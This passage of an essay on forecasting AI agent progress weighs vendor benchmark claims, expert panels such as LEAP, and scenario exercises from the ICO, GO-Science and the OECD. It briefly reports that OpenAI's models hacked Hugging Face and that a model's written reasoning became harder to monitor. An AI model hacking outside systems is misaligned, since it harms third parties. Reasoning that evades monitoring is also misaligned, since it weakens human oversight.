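The July finding isn't neutral evidence either. A company gains from making its model look strong in a launch table, but it may gain from making the model look weak in a risk assessment, because crossing a threshold can bring new obligations. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could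 speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR later estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate is better evidence on speed because it comes from measuring the models that the research produced.

### A predicted date and what followed

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In May 2026, eight months after that deadline, the measured share at Anthropic was "more than 80%".

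Whether Amodei was wrong depends on what counts as code. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments, while the measured figure covers only code merged to production. It also calls the measured figure conservative, because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people. If scripts and experiments count, the prediction may have come true at Anthropic roughly on time. It failed for the software industry as a whole if the estimate cited earlier, that AI writes 27% of the code in use, is even roughly right. Amodei was right about the direction, but a company that had planned its hiring around his date would have been badly misled.

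The same ambiguity affects predictions that are still open. In June 2026, Anthropic expected Claude to write better code than Anthropic's engineers "within the year", which could mean by December 2026 or by June 2027. To learn how late a company's predictions usually come true, a forecaster should write down a date and a resolution criterion for each one when it appears. One late prediction is not enough to estimate a typical delay.

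### Admissions against interest

Companies also publish unflattering information about themselves. OpenAI's launch table showed Astra scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

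These admissions deserve more weight than claims of success because a company has little reason to make them up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would publish a claim of success 90% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false, since the company can often find settings that support the claim. Suppose it would report a safety failure 40% of the time if one had happened and 2% of the time if none had. A reader who initially thought the success and the failure were each 50% likely should move to 64% after the claim of success and to 95% after the admission. Silence is much less informative, since the chance that a failure happened falls only from 50% to 38% if the company doesn't report one.

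An admission has this weight only if the company loses something by it, as it does when it pauses training or shelves a finished product. A warning that a model is dangerously capable may also work as advertising. The hack of Hugging Face is strong evidence that OpenAI failed to control its agents, but not that they can reliably do everyday tasks such as booking the right train.

### Turning a vendor's score into data

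Suppose the consultant reads that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark closest to her websites and apps category. She can correct the figure in five steps.

1. **Find the primary document.** News reports of the same announcement can differ. Mint gives the starting point of Anthropic's index as less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. However many articles repeat a figure, it is one piece of evidence. The 72.6% comes from OpenAI's launch table.

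2. **Record the task, scaffold, budget and scoring.** Small differences in wording matter here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 needed a correction from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had to change "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access, at whichever effort level scored best. It can't go on the same line as the 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is the share of all 108 tasks that the model fully completed.

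3. **Look for an independent run.** The benchmark's authors ran the Claude models in that row of the table themselves, so the 70.2% for Opus 5 is independent. Astra's score is OpenAI's own, and she should check whether the authors have since tested Astra too. If they have, she uses their figure and skips the next step.

4. **Estimate the usual gap.** She collects cases in which a vendor and an outsider tested the same model on the same tasks with the same scoring and a similar scaffold. Otherwise she would be measuring something else, as with the 37 points between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, both of which came from ARC Prize. Suppose the vendor's score was higher by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 points in six such cases (invented figures). The average gap is 4 points, so she corrects 72.6% to 68.6%. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the corrected score runs from about 61% to 76%.

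5. **Enter the corrected figure as data.** The 68.6% becomes one point in her series of partial scores, with its interval, and affects her forecast only through the trend. She shouldn't also count OpenAI's enthusiasm as a separate opinion. If the trend gave a 60% chance that agents will be ready and she averaged it with a 90% chance that she read into the announcement, she would get 75%. The extra 15 points would come from using the same test result twice, along with the optimism of a company that wants her subscription.

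## What can experts add, and how should they be asked?

The consultant's least supported estimate is the 40% she gave to managing correspondence over weeks. She found no benchmark for it, so she has no trend to extend and no vendor's score to correct. Someone who builds or tests agents may still know something useful. For example, Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in a month of emails with a supplier is both ill-defined and slow to confirm, which is a reason to expect correspondence to lag behind code.

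Judgement also matters where there are data. Someone who knows how companies train models may have a view on when current methods will stop producing improvements and the trend will break. Someone also has to judge what scores mean for everyday tasks, such as how often agents would book the right train if they complete 60% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in 2028.

Careless questions produce poor judgements, even from experts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called the answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

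### Running a small panel

Suppose the consultant recruits a developer who builds office agents, a researcher who tests them, and an experienced forecaster with no stake in AI. This is a small group, but its members know different things, whereas three developers from one company would probably overlook the same things.

She then writes a question that all three will interpret the same way. By 31 December 2028, will an agent on general sale for at most $40 a month reach the right outcome in at least 18 of 20 supplier negotiations? She will rebuild the negotiations from her old emails, with actors playing the suppliers.

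The panellists answer privately at first. If the developer announced 90% at the start, the others might move their answers towards it, and she would never learn what they had thought on their own.

She also asks each of them for the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Asking for the early and late dates first helps, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of a range with reasons. In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because growth might have sped up. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She judged her forecast much too conservative, and because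 she had given her reasons, readers could see which assumption had failed.

Next, the panellists read each other's figures and reasons. The consultant may find the reasons more useful than the figures, since she can check some of them. She should also ask what evidence would change the panellists' minds. METR (2025) asked this of experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. When they supposed that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress rose to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. They would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

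Finally, everyone revises in private. They don't have to agree, and pressing them to would hide a disagreement that she needs to know about.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

These steps largely follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Researchers at RAND developed an older method, Delphi, in the 1950s. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, instead weighted experts by how well they answered test questions.

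| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between panellists | Through a coordinator, who circulates anonymous answers and reasons | Open discussion between two private estimates | None needed |
| Rounds | Two or more, often until answers settle | Two | One |
| Final figure | Usually the median of the last round | Usually the average of the second estimates | Average weighted by test results |
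| Main risk | People move to the middle without a new reason | A confident speaker sways the rest | Good test questions are scarce |

In Cooke's method, the organiser knows the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. The consultant could use benchmark scores due for publication next month. For each one, a panellist gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four ranges. If the panellist is well calibrated, the true values should fall into those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, expected shares pᵢ and actual shares sᵢ:

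misfit = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated person would have a misfit at least this large, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher when the ranges are narrower, so nobody can win by giving ranges too wide to miss. A panellist's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff, here 0.05. All the figures in this example are invented:

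| Panellist | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance for correspondence by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 52% | 30% |
| Researcher | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 48% | 50% |
| Developer | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0% | 90% |

The forecaster's misfit is 2 × 10 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)), or about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly 68% of the time. The developer gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. The weighted average is 40%, compared with 57% if all three were weighted equally.

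Ten questions are too few to rely on. If one more true value had landed above the researcher's 95th percentile instead of just below it, her calibration would have dropped to 0.06 and the combined chance to 33%. It is also unclear how far skill at predicting next month's scores carries over to predicting products in 2028.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The consultant can't recruit dozens of leading scientists, but the Forecasting Research Institute has recruited 339 experts for a monthly survey called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 119 experts in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

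Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and criteria for settling them. For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy, with a scoring rule that gives panellists the best expected score when they report what they believe. The survey has no discussion round, so its results are closer to the private first estimates in IDEA than to the final ones.

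In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year an AI model achieves 80% success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
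| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The medians date from the spring because the next two surveys covered other subjects, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Why are the experts so much later than the trend?

METR's trend, extended as described earlier, reaches eight hours at 80% success between September 2026 and the end of January 2027. The experts' median forecast is at least about three years later.

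Old data explain a little of the gap. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. Counting from the survey's opening, the horizon would reach eight hours in February 2027 at four months per doubling, or in September 2027 at the older pace of seven months. Even a panellist who had missed the update and trusted only the slower trend should have forecast 2027.

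The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December 2026 is about one doubling every seven months, a pace that would again reach eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 instead would mean that each doubling after 2026 takes between 29 and 39 months. The two medians may come from different people, but as a group the experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown.

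Experts may foresee obstacles that the trend line leaves out. But the median forecast of someone who thought the trend more likely than not to continue would still fall in 2027. METR looked for obstacles during its eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that progress would slow sharply over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

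The trend may also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust a line fitted through the early years. It doesn't explain the latest growth, though, because the best 80% horizons rose from about half an hour to three hours, which is above the 2-to-30-minute range.

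Errors in the human completion times affect the date less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, that would move the date by about five months.

Some panellists may have been thinking of ordinary work instead of METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35% of real four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. That is far below 80%, so a panellist thinking of such work could sensibly choose a later date. But if success keeps rising along the same S-curve, it will reach 80% around September 2027. Two measurements are too few for a forecast, though these give little reason to choose 2030.

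Lack of time may also have contributed. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question, including the written explanation. Superforecasters spent about twice as long, and in the eighth survey their date was two years earlier than the experts'.

The 2030 forecast looks too late for METR's measure, and the superforecasters' 2028 is easier to defend. The consultant has more reason to take 2030 seriously for her own office, where suppliers contradict themselves and no script checks the result.

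### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The combined forecast for every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Perhaps "task" suggests something a computer could be tested on, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a judge. People asked about occupations had also first considered several particular jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. AI Impacts found that the form of the question also affected forecasts, with people giving later dates when they estimated the chance by a given year than when they named the year for a given chance.

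The consultant can test for this by asking her panel two versions of a question, such as when an agent could do every step of arranging a client visit and when she could stop arranging visits herself. If the answers are years apart, her panellists need to discuss what they are picturing before she uses either answer.

Answers to a clear question can still be misreported. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that description. But if every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "slow", the average answer would still be 23%, even though nobody thought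 "rapid" could be the majority view. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute reworded the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose "rapid".

Predicting what the panel will say is useful because it provides a way to settle questions about a vague concept. The institute did this again in 2026, when it asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. This time the answer was a probability, but it was still about the panel's opinion.

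Short summaries can lose qualifications too. Good Judgment, which supplied LEAP's superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post on the fifth survey made the superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

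### Objections to expert panels

People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues report that 280 of the 4,013 people on LEAP's expert lists, or about 7%, had completed a survey. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Leading AI laboratories employed 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited.

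The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they measured didn't distort the results much. Reweighting can't correct for other reasons people declined to take part, such as a laboratory employee knowing too much about an unreleased model.

The selection of forecasters may explain part of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of smaller groups. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, so we should expect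 it to arrive later. But the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole 23-year gap. Lifland and colleagues work closely together and revised their forecasts after the same METR report, so the consultant should not count theirs as several independent forecasts.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, is harder to rule out. Many LEAP questions include a recent figure for panellists to see. For the share of American work hours that AI would assist, the figure was 2%, but a later version of the source put it at about 4%. Nobody knows how much higher the median forecast of 18% for 2030 would have been with the newer number. Leaving out the figure would be worse, since many panellists would start from a wrong guess. The consultant could show her panel the rate of growth as well as the latest value.

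The most serious objection is that nobody has a record of forecasting events without precedent. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether panellists who do well on short-term questions hold different long-term views. That will help if short-term skill carries over to long-term questions, which is unproven. The objection is much weaker for forecasts of an eight-hour time horizon than for forecasts of AGI, because METR has published many earlier time horizons and forecasters can learn from their mistakes in predicting them. Most of the consultant's own questions also concern events with precedents.

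### Superforecasters, markets and AI forecasters

Knowing a field and estimating probabilities well are separate skills. In LEAP's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little. In an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions. The consultant can therefore ask a good generalist for the forecast with little loss of accuracy, if the generalist has heard the specialists' reasons.

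Prediction platforms can update faster than panels. On Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, people bet play money on the longest 50% horizon of any model released by the end of August. In October 2025, traders put the chance of a result under eight hours at 35%, and by February 2026 they had cut it to 12%. But they kept the chance of 16 hours or more at about 21%, and METR later measured 17.4 hours for a model released in April.

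A platform's question may also differ slightly from the one a user needs answered. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* sounds like LEAP's question, but it counts only Anthropic models of about the size of Claude Opus 4. A larger model, or one from another company, could reach that horizon first without resolving the question.

The consultant won't find a prediction market about her suppliers' emails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the cost of a team of superforecasters at thousands of dollars and several weeks, far more than her question is worth to her. AI forecasters are a cheaper option. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was so small that it could easily have been chance. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, so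 the choice of system matters.

Those results come from ordinary forecasting questions. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and the forecasters did significantly worse. She could reasonably ask a good AI forecaster for the chance that an agent will pass her correspondence test by the end of 2028, and treat the answer as one more panellist's private estimate. She should be more careful with its answer to a conditional question, such as what would happen if a new law required agents to identify themselves in every email.

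## What are scenarios for?

A scenario, unlike a forecast, takes a set of events as given and follows their consequences, so it can help even when nobody can estimate how likely those events are. For example, the consultant has no good way to estimate the chance of a law that makes agents identify themselves in every email. She can still work out what she would do if one passed, including who would write to suppliers that refuse to deal with software.

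*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) gives civil servants five possible futures in which to test their policies. If a policy works in only one of them, its success depends on a guess about which future is coming. The scenarios leave out new action by the UK government because readers are meant to add that themselves. A forecaster, by contrast, would have to include the government's likely response.

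### How people build them

Building scenarios starts with a long list of uncertainties. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, began with 25, including a shortage of training data, a blockade of Taiwan and job losses.

The builders then choose the critical uncertainties, which have a large effect and could plausibly go either way. ICO's *Annex I* explains how the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ranked its list by impact, uncertainty and relevance to its work. The three candidates that remained were how capable agents become, how widely people adopt them and how diverse the market is. Staff drafted four scenarios for each pair of candidates, partly to check whether the two moved together. If capable agents always became popular and weak ones never did, two of the four scenarios for capability and adoption could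 not happen. CFG cut its 25 uncertainties to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others. For example, it removed job losses because they depend largely on what agents can do.

The next step is to combine the uncertainties. If each has two possible values, two uncertainties give 4 combinations, five give 32 and nine give 512. The quickest way to reduce the number is to rule out pairs of values that can't occur together, since each pair appears in a quarter of all combinations. For example, CFG judged that the US and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. That judgement alone rules out 128 of the 512. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, GO-Science reduced 32 combinations to 13 by removing implausible and incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

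Scenario writers leave out some combinations for other reasons. CFG left out a future with powerful, freely downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A finished set of scenarios is therefore not a representative sample of possible futures.

The builders then write an account of each remaining combination. The ICO's staff answered the same questions for every scenario, such as which tasks people give to agents and what complaints the regulator receives, so readers could compare the accounts. Finally, the builders name early signs, which are observable events that suggest which scenario is arriving. A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Impressive launch demonstrations would be of little use as a sign, because companies will give them whether progress is slow or fast.

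### Four designs and their claims about agents

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* uses a two-by-two grid of agent capability and adoption. GO-Science's five scenarios for 2030 combine six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains four scenarios for capability in 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe them in full in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single story with dated events.

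| Exercise | Least capable agents | Most capable agents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Do specific tasks and fail unpredictably | Handle complex problems with more autonomy, but fall short of AGI | None |
| GO-Science | Match a competent assistant at well-defined tasks, with occasional human help | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Do short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human support | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | None |
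| AI Futures Project | Work unreliably as personal assistants in mid-2025 | Surpass all people at all tasks by the end of 2027 | A median for the pace, none for the whole story |

The ICO's grid helps the consultant because it separates what agents can do from whether people use them. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", companies build agents into shopping apps and banking sites even though the agents often make mistakes, and correcting them becomes a routine part of work. In "Agents in waiting", agents are much more reliable, but cost, distrust or unclear liability keeps most organisations from using them. The grid is less useful to her in treating capability as one quantity, because her accounts depend on reliability and the ICO acknowledges that agents could become much faster without becoming more reliable.

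GO-Science's lowest capability score still represents substantial progress. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028, but by 2030 agents navigate well-known websites skilfully and deal with other people on a user's behalf. They sometimes delete emails unexpectedly, and skilled people remain better at negotiating and building relationships. Even these agents could do much of the consultant's office work. Agents keep improving in all five scenarios, so someone who relied only on them would never test a plan against a plateau.

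The OECD set does include a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report* compares it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison shows that a fast-moving technology can stall, but not how likely AI is to do so. Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a rule for extending 50% time horizons to the middle of 2030:

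| Scenario | Rule | Software | Using a computer | Navigating websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over a month | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

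These are 24-hour days, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. A 24-day software task is therefore 576 hours of work, which would take a person working full time more than three months.

The evidence for these scenarios ends in October 2025, and their software figures soon proved too low. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the three scenarios with growth reach only about four to six hours by April 2026, while METR measured 17.4 hours for a model released that month. METR's change of tasks explains only part of the gap. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall well above four hours.

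Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which some abilities lag behind others. In "Forgetful AI", agents carry out jobs with many steps but can't retain what they learn along the way. The consultant could then hand an agent a hotel booking but not a month of emails with a supplier.

*AI 2027* opens with companies advertising agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents often bungle such tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. By early 2026, the leading agent is like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. AI then increasingly speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project calls the pace of change in 2027 roughly its median guess but considers a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible, so that year's progress could take five years or about ten weeks. It is more confident in the account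 up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends. Because the story gives dates, it is easier to check against events than a grid, but a single story gives the consultant little help in planning for slow progress.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Most scenario builders prefer to leave probabilities out. GO-Science puts them outside its scope and argues that calculating them can't resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues also consider the future of AI too uncertain to assign probabilities. CFG decided against adding likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead there.

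Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap and together cover every possibility. GO-Science's scenarios overlap, and the world could start in one and move into another.

But readers are likely to assign probabilities to the scenarios anyway, perhaps without noticing. Someone who treats GO-Science's five scenarios as equally likely gives a slowdown a 40% chance, because progress slows in two of them. Treating the OECD's four as equally likely gives a stall or slowdown a 50% chance. The difference comes from how each team divided up the possibilities, so it isn't evidence about how AI will progress.

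Scenarios also need probabilities before they can be used in a numerical forecast. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being ready for the consultant if progress is slow and a 90% chance if it is fast (invented figures). The overall chance that it will be ready could be anything from 20% to 90% until she estimates how likely slow progress is.

Leaving out probabilities is easier to justify for world politics in 2030 than for agents' ability to book trains in 2028, because trends and expert judgement provide some basis for a number on agents. Even the OECD exercise contains a rough ranking. The nine experts interviewed for it expected performance in 2030 that matched "Progress slows" and "Progress continues", although some also thought a stall or an acceleration plausible.

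Giving a probability to a detailed story creates a different problem. Suppose the consultant imagines that by the end of 2028 a large software company will have built an agent into its office programs, and gives this an 80% chance. If that happens, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent will cost at most $40 a month. If both happen, she gives it a 60% chance of being able to rebook a cancelled train. If all three happen, she sees a 50% chance that her bank will let the agent log in. The chance of the whole story is:

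0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17

As details are added, the probability of the whole story falls from 80% to 56%, 34% and finally 17%, even though each detail is at least 50% likely. Details that support each other lower the story's probability more slowly, but no detail can raise it, because no probability is greater than one. Yet the longer story is easier to picture and may seem more convincing. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts.

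*AI 2027* includes a 30% rise in the stock market during 2026, a protest by 10,000 people in Washington and China's theft of an AI model in February 2027. The chance that all of this happens as written is tiny, but that is a poor objection to the story's central claim, because AI could speed up AI research without any of these events. Similarly, many different stories end with an agent keeping the consultant's books, including one in which it gets her bank statements through her accounting software. The chance of that ending is the sum of the chances of all those stories.

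She can avoid both problems by giving probabilities to ranges of outcomes rather than to stories. If the ranges don't overlap and cover every possible outcome, she can weight them when she combines her sources. A short story for each range then helps her picture it without having to believe every detail.

### The consultant's three scenarios

She bases her own scenarios on one critical uncertainty, how quickly agents improve at using websites and apps. She measures it by the 80% time horizon of agents on sale at the end of 2028.

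She has to estimate the starting point. The leading model of April 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on software tasks. If horizons for computer use are still 40 to 100 times shorter, its horizon there was about two to five minutes. This fits results on the original OSWorld, where leading agents complete about 80% of tasks that take people two minutes.

| Scenario (illustrative) | Pace from April 2026 | Calculated 80% horizon at the end of 2028 | Range she assigns to it |
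|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | First doubling takes six months, each later one 30% longer than the last | 24 to 60 minutes | Under 1 hour |
| Central | One doubling every six months | 1.3 to 3.3 hours | 1 to 8 hours |
| Fast | One doubling every four months | 9 to 22 hours | Over 8 hours |

The slow path uses the OECD paper's rule for slowing progress. The central path uses Epoch AI's reported rate of about two doublings a year. The fast path uses the four-month doubling time that Hobbs and colleagues give for OSWorld, an estimate based on little data.

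In the slow scenario, an agent in 2028 can book a simple return train journey but loses track when a trip involves two clients and a hotel. The consultant checks every booking before paying, and the assistant stays for both years. The early sign is that at least two of the largest AI companies cut their planned spending on data centres during 2027. Hobbs and colleagues list falling investment among the possible causes of slower progress, and a cut would probably become public before its full effect on new agents was visible.

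In the central scenario, an agent can arrange a whole client visit by the summer of 2028, and it asks her what to do if the hotel is full. It still can't negotiate a date with three suppliers over several weeks, so she keeps the assistant for fewer hours in the second year. To get an early sign, she runs ten trial bookings in spring 2027 and changes the travel date halfway through each. If an agent adjusts correctly in at least eight, it has largely overcome the weakness with mid-task changes that OSWorld 2.0 found. She expects that improvement to come before agents can handle much longer jobs.

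In the fast scenario, agents reliably finish jobs of an hour or two by the end of 2027, and she uses the break clause in the assistant's contract. During 2028, agents take over day-long jobs and most of her correspondence. The early sign is an independent test before October 2027 in which an agent fully completes at least 70% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Based on METR's curve, an agent would by then complete 66% to 80% of tasks of that benchmark's median length on the fast path, and 46% to 64% on the central path. As a rough check, the same calculation gives 14% to 26% for April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% in June.

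The benchmark would be much less useful for separating slow progress from central progress, because the slow path gives 39% to 57% on the same date, so her other two signs concern spending and a specific weakness. None of the three signs is conclusive. For example, companies might cut spending because training had become cheaper. And if her bank and the travel sites block agents, she could see the fast sign in 2027 and still need the assistant in 2028.

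## Which assumptions move the forecast date most?

The consultant's three scenarios differ in how quickly agents improve. They also depend on her assumptions about how capable agents were in April 2026 and how far their skill with websites lagged behind their skill with software. An error in any of these assumptions would move the forecast date. She can use sensitivity analysis to find which error would move it most, and so which figure she should try hardest to improve.

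### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, keep the others fixed and recalculate. The earlier formula for a crossing date multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the target. This table starts from the April 2026 model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

| Doubling time | Source | Days to reach 8 hours | Days to reach 40 hours |
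|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's newer tasks, models since 2024 | 122 | 328 |
| 122 days | Four months, roughly the recent pace | 167 | 450 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 268 | 723 |

METR measured the doubling times of 89 and 196 days on 50% horizons. The table assumes that 80% horizons grow at the same pace, as they nearly did in the original study by Kwa and colleagues.

An error in the doubling time adds up with each remaining doubling. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings away and 40 hours is 3.7, so the gap between the fastest and slowest rows grows from 146 days at eight hours to 395 at 40. An error in the starting horizon moves both dates by the same amount. If the true figure is 20% above 3.1 hours, the central dates come only about 32 days sooner, and if it is 20% below, about 39 days later.

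The kind of work can matter more than either. METR found doubling times of two to six months across software, maths contests and science questions, which would put the 40-hour date 225 to 675 days away. At four months per doubling, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use adds 21 to 27 months to the forecast.

These comparisons depend on the ranges she tries. The slowest doubling time in the table is 2.2 times the fastest, but she tries an error of only 20% in the starting horizon. If the starting horizon were also wrong by a factor of 2.2, the central dates would move by 139 days.

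Changing one input at a time also doesn't show how two errors combine. For the 40-hour target, a doubling time of 196 days instead of 122 adds 273 days, and halving the starting horizon adds 122. Together they add 469 days, 74 more than the sum of the separate delays, because the extra doubling takes 196 days instead of 122.

### Sampling all the inputs together

Monte Carlo simulation allows for such combinations. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then draws a random value from each and calculates the date. Repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times produces a distribution of dates.

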